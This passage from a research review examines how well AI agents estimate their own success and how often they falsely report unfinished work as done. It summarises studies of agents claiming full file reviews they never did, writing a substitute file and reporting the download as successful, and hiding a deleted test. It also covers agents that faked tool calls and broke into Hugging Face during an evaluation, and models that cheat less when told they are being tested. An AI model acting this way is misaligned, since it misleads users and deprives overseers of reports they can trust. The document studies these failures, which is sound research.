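Garikaparthi and colleagues chose these transcripts as examples, and the agents in them weren't stating probabilities, so the transcripts don't show how large the error usually is. Agents also misread evidence as worse than it was. One launched three training jobs, took the empty logs as a sign of failure, and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. In all these cases, the agent could have settled the question with a quick check but didn't make one.

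### Reviewing a finished patch

A reviewer has more information than a forecaster because it can inspect the solution. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the reviewing agents were still too optimistic, by 39 points for GPT-5.2-Codex, 55 for Gemini 3 Pro and 34 for Claude Opus 4.5. They could read the patch and the surrounding code but couldn't run anything, so these figures are weak evidence about reviewers with access to tests.

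All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly less well when reviewing the patch than when forecasting before the work began. Claude's AUROC was 0.64 before the work and 0.55 after it. None of the differences is statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that seeing the patch didn't noticeably help.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch makes the reviewer more confident and shifts its attention from how hard the task was to how sensible the code looks. On the qutebrowser dark-mode task, their example, the forecaster had estimated a 45% chance of success. The reviewer gave the failed patch 82%, commenting that it handled different software versions and that its logic seemed sound.

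Reassurance may well explain this case, but it fits the averages poorly. If patches generally reassured reviewers, estimates should be higher after the work than before it. They rose by only three points for GPT-5.2-Codex, and fell slightly for Claude and a lot for Gemini. The big jump came between the last checkpoint and the finished patch, where Claude's average rose from 17% to 61%. A reviewer of the patch sees only tidy code, without the false starts in the full record, and that could matter as much as the patch's plausibility.

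Favouritism towards their own work isn't the main cause of the models' overconfidence either. On a sample of 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini both overestimated, on average, their own patches and each other's. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches higher than its own, at 91% compared with 72%.

Reviewing finished work helps in some other settings. When Barkan and colleagues asked models to reflect on their submitted work, several Sonnet models became significantly better at telling their successes from their failures. In the household study, all eight models described the outcome more accurately afterwards than they had predicted it, although they still overestimated what they had completed. Their confidence also rose, so they remained overconfident. After the work, confidence separated right from wrong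 judgments better in five models and worse in three. A household agent can often see the result of its work, such as whether the television is on or the door is shut, which isn't possible for a model reading a patch whose tests nobody has run yet.

A data analysis can fail without any visible sign. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) had a supervising agent read finished analyses and estimate how often a repeat, with slightly different but reasonable choices, would reach a more positive conclusion. The correlation between these estimates and the results of actual repeats was 0.34 when the data contained a real effect, but only 0.18 when there was no effect, which is when an analyst would most need a warning.

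### Asking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the reviewer to find problems in the patch before giving an estimate, instead of asking whether the patch was correct. With these instructions, the reviewer took almost twice as many steps, and the cost per patch rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

One patch was supposed to make OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, return an extra identifier in its search results by adding one line to a list of fields to fetch. The ordinary reviewer saw that the code treated other identifiers the same way and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further and found that another function, which prepares the results for display, would still leave the identifier out. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

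Estimates fell for all three models:

| Model | Gap, ordinary review | Gap, bug-finding | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 39 points | 26 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55 points | 40 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34 points | 20 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

A smaller gap doesn't prove that the reviewers found real bugs. Telling a reviewer to look for problems could simply lower its estimates for all patches, which improves calibration when most patches fail. To separate the two effects, Kaddour and colleagues measured how far the estimates fell on patches that worked and on patches that didn't. An equal drop on both leaves the AUROC about the same, whereas a larger drop on the failures means that the reviewers found real bugs.

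For GPT-5.2-Codex, estimates fell by 11 points on working patches and 12 on failed ones, so the bug-finding instructions only made it more pessimistic. Correcting its ordinary estimates with a curve fitted to known outcomes reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug-finding. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on working patches and 16 on failed ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. Neither difference is statistically significant with 100 tasks, though both suggest that the models became better at telling working patches from failed ones.

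Even with bug-finding, none of the models' estimates were as accurate as predicting the model's overall success rate for every task. Claude came closest, with a Brier score of 0.26 against 0.20 for that constant prediction (lower is better).

Kaddour and colleagues also combined the estimates from before and after the work. Taking the lower of the two reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's gap to 29 points but left its AUROC at 0.57. Taking the higher one raised the AUROC to 0.68, the best result for that model, but widened the gap to 44 points. The second method is therefore better for deciding which patches to check first, even though its estimates are more inflated.

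### People and chatbots after a drawing game

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared 164 people with two chatbots in a game like Pictionary, where players guessed what rough sketches were meant to show. After a practice round, each player predicted how many of the next 20 sketches they would get right. They then made their guesses and, without being told the answers, estimated how many they had got right. Each chatbot played 30 times.

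| Player | Predicted beforehand | Estimated afterwards | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.1 | 12.9 | 12.4 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 14.4 | 0.9 |

People's estimates became slightly more accurate, while both chatbots' became much less accurate. Gemini got fewer than one sketch in 20 right but afterwards estimated that it had got 14 right. Yet the AUROC for individual guesses was 0.76 for ChatGPT and 0.74 for Gemini, close to people's 0.79. The chatbots' confidence partly distinguished right guesses from wrong ones, but their estimates of the total did not reflect this.

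Cash and colleagues suggest that people draw on the experience of doing the task, such as how easily an answer came to mind, and that chatbots have no such experience. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's own account of the research, reports that only the humans seemed able to adjust their expectations afterwards.

That claim is too strong, because the same researchers got different results with trivia. On 22 questions with two possible answers each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted 14.1 correct answers, estimated 15.1 afterwards and got 16.2. Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimate also moved towards its true score. People predicted 11.2 and got 11.5, but afterwards they estimated 9.7, which is below the 11 they could expect from random guessing.

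## Agents that report finished work they have not finished

When an agent stops work on a task, it usually writes a short report, and users often accept the work based on that report alone. A false completion claim is a report that work is done when the record shows that it is not. The agent states that it fixed the bug or read the files, and nobody has asked it how likely that is to be true.

Five studies from 2026 measured how often agents make false or unsupported claims about their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used a test called OverclaimBench, in which they asked agents to review collections of files and checked which files the agents had opened. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' claims of success with the databases they were meant to change, in simulated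 customer service and in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran agents on websites they had altered to make ordinary tasks harder.

The other two studies used SWE-chat, a public collection of real conversations between programmers and coding agents. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked individual reports by hand against the record of the work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used a language model to flag whole sessions in which the agent overstated its success.

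| Study | What counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Report claims a full review or doesn't disclose that it was partial | Reviews that left at least one file unopened | 80.4% |
| Advani, customer service | Closing message claims a completed action | Failed tasks | 36% |
| Advani, AppWorld | Agent records its status as "success" | Failed tasks with a recorded status, in two agent designs | 75.8% |
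| Yin and colleagues | Required change is missing or the agent changed something it shouldn't have | Runs on altered sites that the agent declared finished | 54% to 85%, depending on the agent |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one claim about the work is false or goes beyond the evidence | Sampled work reports | 37.2% |
| Zhang | Severe overselling | Sampled SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |

The last two rates differ by a factor of about 20, though they come from the same collection of conversations. Yang and colleagues counted any report with an unsupported claim, even if the claim might have been true. Zhang counted only cases that were blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into a live product. Under Zhang's rule, the rate was 0.1% in coding sessions at Transluce, the research organisation where Zhang works.

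A rate among failures can also make false claims of success seem more common than they are. The customer-service agents completed 82% of their tasks, so they falsely claimed success in only about 6% of all runs. AppWorld's 75.8% comes from older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 and excludes 3,120 runs in which the agent recorded no status. Advani's rates ranged from 13% to 89% of failures across models and benchmarks.

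Four of the six main browser agents declared 99% to 100% of their runs on altered sites finished. If an agent declares every run finished, the share of its declarations that are wrong equals its failure rate. GPT-5.4-mini passed 15% of the altered tasks, and 85% of its declarations were wrong. Declarations from these four agents therefore carried almost no information, but the agents weren't necessarily more inclined to claim success on tasks they had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared only about 65% of their runs finished, and more than half of those runs had failed.

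### Reviews that skipped files

OverclaimBench provides the most detailed results on recent models. Smyth and colleagues tested 12 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Grok-4.6, with 20 runs per scenario. The agents had to audit the security of a billing service, review cloud infrastructure, decide whether a payments service was ready for release, check 240 mathematical proofs, and plan a software team's work from 519 documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code.

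A file counted as opened if the agent had seen at least one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. They had room to read everything, since the largest collection took up 76% of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The prompt also asked them to explain how they had scoped the review, so an agent that had skipped files could have said so there.

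In 409 of the 774 incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything. In another 213 it did not mention the gap, and in 152 it admitted the gap. Only the 409 explicit claims are false completion claims in the strict sense, and they make up 53% of the incomplete reviews and 36% of all runs. Grok-4.6 made 8 explicit claims and 54 omissions, while Claude Opus 5 made 36 explicit claims and no omissions. Counting both as misleading, Opus 5 had the lowest rate, at 59% of its incomplete reviews, and GPT-5.6-luna had the highest, at 96%.

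The researchers had planted defects in the files to see whether the skipped reading mattered. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted the gap did worst, missing 76.8%, although their users at least knew that the review was partial. These comparisons mix scenarios of different difficulty. The proof review, for example, had more admissions and its defects were generally harder to spot, so the ratio of 1.8 is only a rough measure of the harm from false claims. Reading still clearly mattered, since agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't.

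These rates apply to laborious reviews, not to coding work in general. Smyth and colleagues used large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Claude models.

### Misjudging the work or misreporting it

An agent that reports unfinished work as finished may have misjudged the work, or it may have registered that something was missing and misreported it. Only misjudgement is evidence about the model's private estimate of its odds. If false reports come from misjudgement, a misaligned model may be just as wrong about a covert plan. If they come from misreporting, the model may know its chances much better than its reports suggest, and people who judge its self-knowledge by those reports would underrate it.

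The rates above mostly can't distinguish the two. Smyth and colleagues use a definition that requires no inference about intent, and Zhang's category of overselling includes both overconfident statements and false ones. Yin and colleagues call most of their cases "belief failures", but they assign this label when an agent declares the run finished and a required change is missing, even if the agent doesn't claim success. The label therefore isn't independent evidence of what the agent believed.

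In some cases, though, the agent had little reason to doubt its success. In 504 of the browser runs, the altered site sent a message that an action had succeeded but changed nothing on the server. About 70% of these runs failed. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return an item to a shop, received the false confirmation and said it was finished at the fifth step without checking the order. It should have checked, but nothing it had seen showed that the return had failed.

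Similar mistakes occur in real programming work. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that added code to create missing database tables and told the user that this ensured the tables would exist. The agent reread its code only after the user restarted the server and got the same errors. It then found that the code discarded every instruction to create a table, because each one began with a comment.

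In one OverclaimBench test, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a proof with a planted error and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs that approved the proof, the model restated the bad step in its correct textbook form without mentioning the change. The researchers suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking what was written. Yet in some of these runs the model also reported that it had checked the proof line by line, which is harder to excuse as a mathematical mistake.

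Language models also have trouble spotting false claims of completion when they judge another agent's work and have none of their own to defend. Advani gave records of customer-service runs to five other models and asked whether the agent had completed the task. Their AUROC never exceeded 0.65, even when Advani removed the agent's closing message or supplied the full requirements of the task. This makes it more plausible that the agents themselves couldn't tell they hadn't finished, but it doesn't prove it, because the judges are language models too and may miss the same errors.

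### When the record shows the problem

Other cases look much more like misreporting. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, studied agents that run into an obstacle, conceal the failure and do something the user didn't ask for. The researchers created the obstacles with broken tools and missing files. In their illustrative example, an agent finds that its download tool is unavailable, writes the document itself, saves it and reports that the download succeeded. The agent had evidently registered that the tool didn't work, since that was why it wrote a substitute.

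Zhang gives an example from real use in which an agent had to convert a set of software tests to a new system. In its reasoning, the agent wrote "There's one test that I removed" and added that most of the core functionality was intact. It then reported, with a green tick, that it had converted the integration tests. The agent hadn't simply lost track of the deletion, since it had noted it just before writing the report. But it may have considered the deletion too minor to mention, which would be poor judgement about what the user needed to know rather than a plan to deceive.

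A current model, Claude Fable 5.2, may have the same problem. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that some of the numbers in the model's descriptions of its solutions to a set of programming tasks differed from the numbers in the code, and the difference changed what the solution did. The descriptions had looked honest, so peralice at first thought the model had almost stopped cheating on these tasks. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

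The most deliberate case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' records. According to Smyth and colleagues' summary of its findings, agents that expected the scorer to inspect their records experimented with tampering, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 records contained clearly faked tool calls. An agent that fakes a tool call presumably knows that it didn't make the real one. But these agents were trying to beat an evaluation, so their behaviour is little evidence of how often agents misreport ordinary jobs.

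OverclaimBench falls somewhere between these cases and the honest mistakes. An agent's context includes every file it opened, so it had the information needed for an accurate report. But it would have to compare those files with the full list, and after hundreds of documents it could sincerely be wrong about the last few. That explanation fits poorly for agents that had read less than a tenth of the material, which claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

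The agents also wrote misleading reviews when they worked without subagents, the helper agents to which some of them delegated reading, so they weren't just repeating subagents' mistaken summaries. When Smyth and colleagues told six of the models to do all the work themselves, 81% of the incomplete reviews were still misleading. Requiring subagents made incomplete reviews less common, but 94% of the incomplete ones were misleading.

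The household study, *EmbodiedMonitor*, has the same problem. It compares a model's reports and stated confidence with the true state of the simulated room, but it has no separate measure of what the model believed. The model that ate an eggplant instead of the bread may have mistaken one for the other, or it may have produced a favourable report without checking. High stated confidence doesn't show which happened, because the model could misstate its confidence too.

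### Telling the two apart

Asking the agent afterwards whether its report was accurate is the obvious test, but an admission would be hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues built their catalogue of false claims from cases in which a user objected and the agent then admitted the problem. In the database example, the agent discovered its mistake only by looking again, so its admission doesn't show what it knew when it wrote the report. Models may also give in to a user who insists that something is wrong. Smyth and colleagues left such questioning out of their benchmark runs to make the agents less likely to recognise a test.

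A more careful test would ask agents with accurate reports and agents with false ones how likely their reports were to be accurate, using the same neutral wording and before either group could recheck its work. If the agents with false reports gave much lower probabilities, they had information that they left out. If both groups gave the same answer, misjudgement would be more likely, although an agent determined to keep up a false story would give that answer too.

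Researchers could also change the agents' reasons for being accurate. After the agents have stopped work and can read nothing more, but before they write their reports, researchers could tell half of them that a program will compare each report with the log. If this half made far fewer false claims, that would show that the other agents could have reported accurately but didn't. In a related experiment on cheating, Peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. This cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate in one obvious trap from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed. The experiment measured shortcuts rather than false reports, but it shows that a single sentence can greatly change a current model's behaviour.

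In Advani's customer-service data, false claims made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom support, where the simulated customer could check whether the repair had worked. This checking may explain the gap, either because the customer's replies corrected agents that had misjudged their work or because agents avoided claims that the customer could immediately disprove. However, the telecom tasks also differ from the others in many other ways.

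When an agent's written reasoning mentions a problem, as it did with the deleted test, that is direct evidence that the agent knew about it. An agent may still know about a problem that its reasoning leaves out, since a model can use information without writing it down. Reasoning can also lead a model to a false conclusion. In the customer-service tasks, Qwen3-Max-Thinking falsely reported success in 79% of its failures, the highest rate of any model, and Advani found that its reasoning tended to justify calling the task complete instead of checking that it was. Probes that read a model's internal activity could help when the reasoning doesn't mention the problem, but researchers would first have to show that a probe can detect whether an agent noticed that it hadn't opened a file.

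### Training that rewards looking successful

In the April 2026 post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt argued that such reports come from "apparent-success-seeking". Smyth and colleagues summarise his view as saying that agents oversell incomplete work because they optimise for the appearance of success rather than for success or honesty. Zhang started from the same idea and looked for agents that create a false impression of success after mistakes the user would want to know about.

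Training could produce this tendency by rewarding models for attempts that a grader, either a person or another model, rates highly. If the grader sees only the final report, a model that admits to skipping half the files may score lower than one that falsely claims to have read them all. Longer tasks also take more work to complete, while claiming to have completed them takes no more effort.

Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI similarly attributed its earlier model o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Perhaps the training taught models to admit when a task is impossible, but not when they have skipped part of a possible one.

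Smyth and colleagues also describe how a model could learn to report unfinished work as finished even if the graders never reward a false report. If the training tasks are short enough that the model always does the work it reports, then finishing the work and reporting it finished earn the same reward, and the model could learn to do either. The difference would appear only later, on a job long enough to make skipping work worthwhile. The researchers tested neither explanation.

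Even if Greenblatt is right about the training, the model may not know that its report is false. A model that has produced thousands of successful-looking endings may write "all files reviewed" by reflex, because that's how reviews end, much as a person answers "fine" when asked how they are. The report would then not be based on any estimate of what the model did, so it would be neither a misjudgement nor a deliberate misreport.

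Several results fit the reflex explanation well. In OverclaimBench, whether an agent claimed a full review hardly depended on how much it had read, and more capable models in the Claude and GPT families were no more honest about incomplete reviews. In AppWorld, Advani found agents that looked up information, changed nothing and then recorded success. Advani also found that false reports of success were more common on easier tasks, where agents stopped after little exploration.

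A reflex can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes do report failure. Claude Opus 5 reported the gap in 41% of its incomplete reviews, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 4%. *An agent's account of its own work is not evidence of what …* describes a small test of logging in to a website, in which Mistral Small reported honestly in 18 of 20 runs when the login page visibly came back, but never when the failure was subtle. So a strong enough sign of failure can override the reflex. This also fits an agent that believes it has succeeded until something obvious contradicts it.

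The best evidence that misjudgement is part of the problem comes from the models that reviewed finished patches for Kaddour and colleagues, since they had no report of their own to defend. Their estimates were too high on average, which a habit of talking up the work could explain. But that habit wouldn't explain why the estimates barely differed between working and failed patches. Unless the models were hiding which patches they doubted, they mostly didn't know which ones worked, at least when they couldn't run tests.

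## Acting on the estimate and learning from failure

An agent can use its estimated chance of success to decide whether to take a job. If the job pays *R* on success and costs *C* on failure, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the expected profit is *pR* − (1 − *p*)*C*, which is positive only when *p* is above *C*/(*R* + *C*). The agent should therefore accept any job with better than even odds if *R* and *C* are equal, but only jobs with odds above 90% if *C* is nine times *R*. An overconfident agent that follows this rule will take jobs it should turn down. The same arithmetic applies to a covert plan, where the main downside is getting caught.

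The contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues tested how well models make such choices, and whether a few failures teach them to choose better.

### Nine contracts in a row

The researchers identified 271 BigCodeBench problems that every model they had tested solved (solvable) and 193 that every model failed (unsolvable). They then listed all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of nine contracts, each either solvable or unsolvable. They filled each sequence with randomly chosen problems, never repeating one within a sequence.

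At every position, half of the sequences have a solvable contract, regardless of what came before it. A model that accepts every contract therefore wins a dollar as often as it loses one and earns nothing on average, as does a model that declines every contract or accepts at random. The expected profit per contract, in dollars, is half the difference between the share of solvable contracts the model accepts and the share of unsolvable ones it accepts. A model with perfect self-knowledge accepts all the solvable contracts and none of the unsolvable ones, so it earns 50 cents per contract on average, or $4.50 per sequence.

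For each contract, the model gave its estimate and its decision in one short reply. If it accepted, it wrote the code and was then told whether the code had passed. All of this stayed in the conversation, so by the ninth contract a model that had accepted every one had eight results in the conversation, about half of them failures on average. If it declined, it got no feedback on whether it would have succeeded. The feedback could therefore correct overconfidence but not excessive caution.

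The prompt also pushed models towards caution, with instructions to decline any contract they weren't confident about and an explanation that failing on an accepted contract meant they had been overconfident. So the experiment tests whether models can use their failures when told what those failures mean, and they might not draw the same lesson without that explanation.

### Profit from saying no

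GPT-4.1 hardly learned anything. Its average estimate and the share of contracts it accepted barely changed from the first contract to the ninth, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became somewhat less overconfident and much more selective. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the contracts it was offered, the right share, and its profits rose.

Sonnet 3.5 did not get better at telling good contracts from bad ones. Its AUROC didn't improve over the nine contracts, while GPT-4.1's improved slightly. An invented example shows how profits can rise anyway. Suppose a model sees 100 contracts, 50 of them solvable, and gives each one an estimate of either 90% or 70%:

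| Estimate | Solvable | Unsolvable | Profit from accepting these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35 | 15 | $20 |
| 70% | 15 | 35 | −$20 |
| All contracts | 50 | 50 | $0 |

If the model accepts every contract, its gains on one group cancel its losses on the other, and it earns nothing. If it accepts only the contracts it rates at 90%, it earns $20. Its AUROC is 0.70 in both cases because it ranks the contracts in the same order. Declining more contracts raises its earnings only because it already had some ability to rank them. A model that declined half at random would still earn nothing.

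Among the other models, profits rose substantially for the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, mostly because they accepted fewer contracts. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Discrimination improved a little in most models and got worse in several of the smaller ones. Every model's average estimate stayed above 50% to the end, though a model could have made a fairly accurate estimate just by counting its own successes.

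The choice of problems also limits what the results can show about self-knowledge. The solvable contracts were ones that every tested model could solve, and the unsolvable ones were ones that none had solved. (The researchers replaced some problems when testing GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which came out later.) A model could therefore do well just by recognising which problems are hard for language models in general.

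Keeping failures in a model's context can also do some harm. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) tested agents in ALFWorld, a text-based game about household chores, and inserted turns containing invalid actions and the resulting error messages. These turns reduced success by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than neutral text of the same length. The effect is small, and an invalid move in a game differs from a failed contract, but the result suggests that a record of failures may slightly lower the odds of success that the model is trying to estimate.

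For an improvement to last beyond the conversation, the model itself has to change. For example, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* trains an agent on the outcomes of its own attempts.

### Taking the estimates at face value

Barkan and colleagues' companion post, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (2025), separates the error in a model's average estimate from its ability to tell tasks it can solve from tasks it can't. The models only estimate their chance of success, and a fixed rule accepts every contract whose estimate is above a threshold. The reward and the penalty are again a dollar each, and half of the contracts are solvable.

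The direct approach takes the model's estimates at face value and accepts contracts using a 50% threshold. GPT-4.1 was so overconfident that it accepted every contract under this rule, failed half of them, and made no profit. The recalibrated approach uses all of the model's actual results to choose the most profitable threshold. This raised GPT-4.1's profit to about 0.1 dollars per contract, only about a fifth of the 0.5 dollars that perfect self-knowledge would have earned. The rest was lost because GPT-4.1's estimates poorly separated the contracts it would complete from those it would fail.

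The recalibrated approach represents a user who has recorded how often the model was right, or a future model that has learned to discount its own optimism. It beats chance only when the mix of solvable and unsolvable contracts is fairly even. If 90% of the contracts are solvable, accepting everything already earns 0.8 per contract, and a model that is poor at telling the two kinds apart will rarely identify one worth declining. If hardly any are solvable, declining them all is usually best.

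In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) gave newer models their actual track records. Six models estimated their chances of fixing each of 93 software bugs. The researchers used each estimate to calculate the lowest price at which the model should take the job, given a $2 penalty for failure. The model got the job if a randomly drawn price between $0 and $1 was at least that high.

Some models earned less here than they could have because they underestimated their chances. GPT-5.2 estimated its chances at 63% on average but solved 81% of the bugs. It won only 5% of the auctions and earned $0.006 per task, compared with $0.385 if it had known exactly which bugs it could fix. Gemini 3 Pro overestimated its chances (93%, against an actual 81%), won 85% of the auctions and earned the most of the six models. Overconfidence does little harm when most of the jobs are solvable. The underestimates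 may be partly due to the setup, because the models worked in a harness with better tools than the forecasting prompt described.

Fradkin and Krishnan then used the prompt to tell the model its success rate and average stated confidence on the other tasks. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.107 to 0.062, and different models won the auctions, but average profit went from $0.085 to $0.082 per task. They attribute the lack of improvement in profit to weak judgement of individual tasks, which also limited GPT-4.1.

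### Rational choices from inflated estimates

A model's bad decisions could come from bad estimates or from failing to act on its estimates. Barkan and colleagues conclude that they came mostly from bad estimates, because the models' choices were approximately rational given the odds they stated.

They first tested whether each model consistently accepted contracts when its estimate was above some cut-off and declined them when it was below. A rational agent's cut-off can depend on how much money it has, so they grouped the decisions by the model's winnings so far, from −$8 to $8, and found the best-fitting cut-off for each group. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. This is good evidence of consistency, but a model that accepts almost every contract would also pass, with a cut-off near zero.

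The second test worked out how much each model seemed to value money. At the cut-off *p*, a rational agent is indifferent between accepting and declining, so with *u*(*w*) as the value it places on having *w* dollars:

*p* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*)

Applying this at each level of winnings gives the whole curve. For every model, the curve rose with wealth, as it should for an agent that prefers more money to less, but this adds little to the first test because the curve had to rise. Rearranging the equation shows that the value of gaining a dollar equals (1 − *p*)/*p* times the value of losing one, and this ratio is positive for any cut-off between 0% and 100%.

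The shape of the curve shows that all the models were risk averse, since they turned down some contracts that were profitable by their own estimates. A cut-off of 75%, for example, means that gaining a dollar counts only a third as much as losing one. The models were less risk averse when they had lost more than $2, a little like people who take bigger gambles when they are behind.

Risk aversion explains why a small drop in confidence led Sonnet 3.5 to decline so many contracts. If a model accepts a contract only when it estimates at least an 80% chance of success, and most of its estimates are between 80% and 90%, lowering them all by five points moves many below the cut-off. Risk aversion also helped the models here, because a high cut-off partly makes up for inflated estimates.

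However, the models may not have been averse to risk. A model would produce the same cut-off if it reported an 80% chance of success but acted as though the chance were 50%, or if it were following the instruction to decline when not confident. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, which matters because a model that acts on lower odds than it reports is less overconfident than its reported percentages suggest. The companion post leaves out risk aversion because, it argues, a rational agent should hardly care about risk when the stakes are small compared with its total wealth.

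### When the stakes change

Success on a contract always earned a dollar and failure always lost a dollar, so the experiment couldn't show whether models become more careful when the penalty for failure rises. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty for wrong answers to exam questions. A right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. A model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident when the penalty is 10 points, and at least 99% confident when it is 100.

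The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of extremely hard questions, GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was 51% when the penalty was 10 or more, and only 19% of its choices to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then applied the correct rule to the models' stated confidence, and all ten models' scores improved. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.69 to −0.004. The stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the models weren't acting on. But it was still too high, since at these penalties none of the ten models scored above zero, the score for never answering.

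This conflicts with the contract results less than it seems to, because a consistent cut-off can still be the wrong one. A model could apply the same cut-off whether a mistake loses it one point or 100. The format probably matters too. The contract prompt required a percentage followed by a yes or no, so the model made its choice just after writing down the number, and a choice that contradicted the number would have been odd. Exam questions call for an answer, which models have had a lot of practice giving.

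Even the leading models of 2026 often answer when they would do better to decline. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gives Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43 on this test. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model got about 24% of the questions wrong and declined only about 9%. These figures don't show whether it was overconfident about the questions it got wrong or reluctant to decline.

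Reasoning before the decision may help models take the stakes into account. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had models make predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and then either act on the prediction or pass the case to a person. When told how accurate the prediction was likely to be and that a mistake was four times as bad as asking for help, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 64% of the time without reasoning and 79% with it. But reasoning alone isn't enough, since two of the models that ignored the penalties in the exam experiment were reasoning models.

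### Confidence inferred from behaviour

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also measured models' confidence without asking for it. They first told each model how accurate its predictions were, varying the figure, and recorded how often it passed cases to a person. Then they recorded how often it did so without being given a figure. If a model passes on 30% of cases both when told that its predictions are 85% accurate and when told nothing, it is behaving as though it were 85% accurate.

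By this measure, models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of case. Averaged over all the cases, their implied accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while their real accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%. So overconfidence often shows up in what models do, as well as in what they say.

A model's confidence had little relation to its caution. The accuracy at which a model was equally likely to act or ask for help ranged from 53% to above 100%, so some models usually asked for help even when told they were almost certainly right. Mixtral 8x7B was both the most overconfident model and one of the most cautious.

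In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with an option not to answer. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence, calculated from its token probabilities, was about 77%.

To test whether a model's confidence causes it to answer or abstain, the researchers changed the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B, by adding or subtracting a pattern that distinguished its more confident answers from its less confident ones. It abstained on 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence as far as they could, and on 7.0% when they raised it. This is strong evidence that the pattern affects whether the model abstains. However, the researchers found the pattern by comparing the model's confidence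 in its best answer with its confidence in abstaining, so it may partly represent a tendency to abstain.

Kumaran and colleagues also asked the models, separately, to rate their confidence in words. These ratings correlated only weakly with the token probabilities (about 0.3 to 0.4) and were worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Yet in all four models, they helped predict which questions the model would skip, even after accounting for the token probabilities. A model's stated confidence therefore seems to reflect some, but not all, of what guides its choices.

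### Handing questions to a teammate

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) borrows an idea from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can opt out of a difficult test. In its Delegate Game, a model never has to state its confidence. It first sees how a teammate did on earlier questions, then answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate, with the aim of getting as many right as possible as a team.

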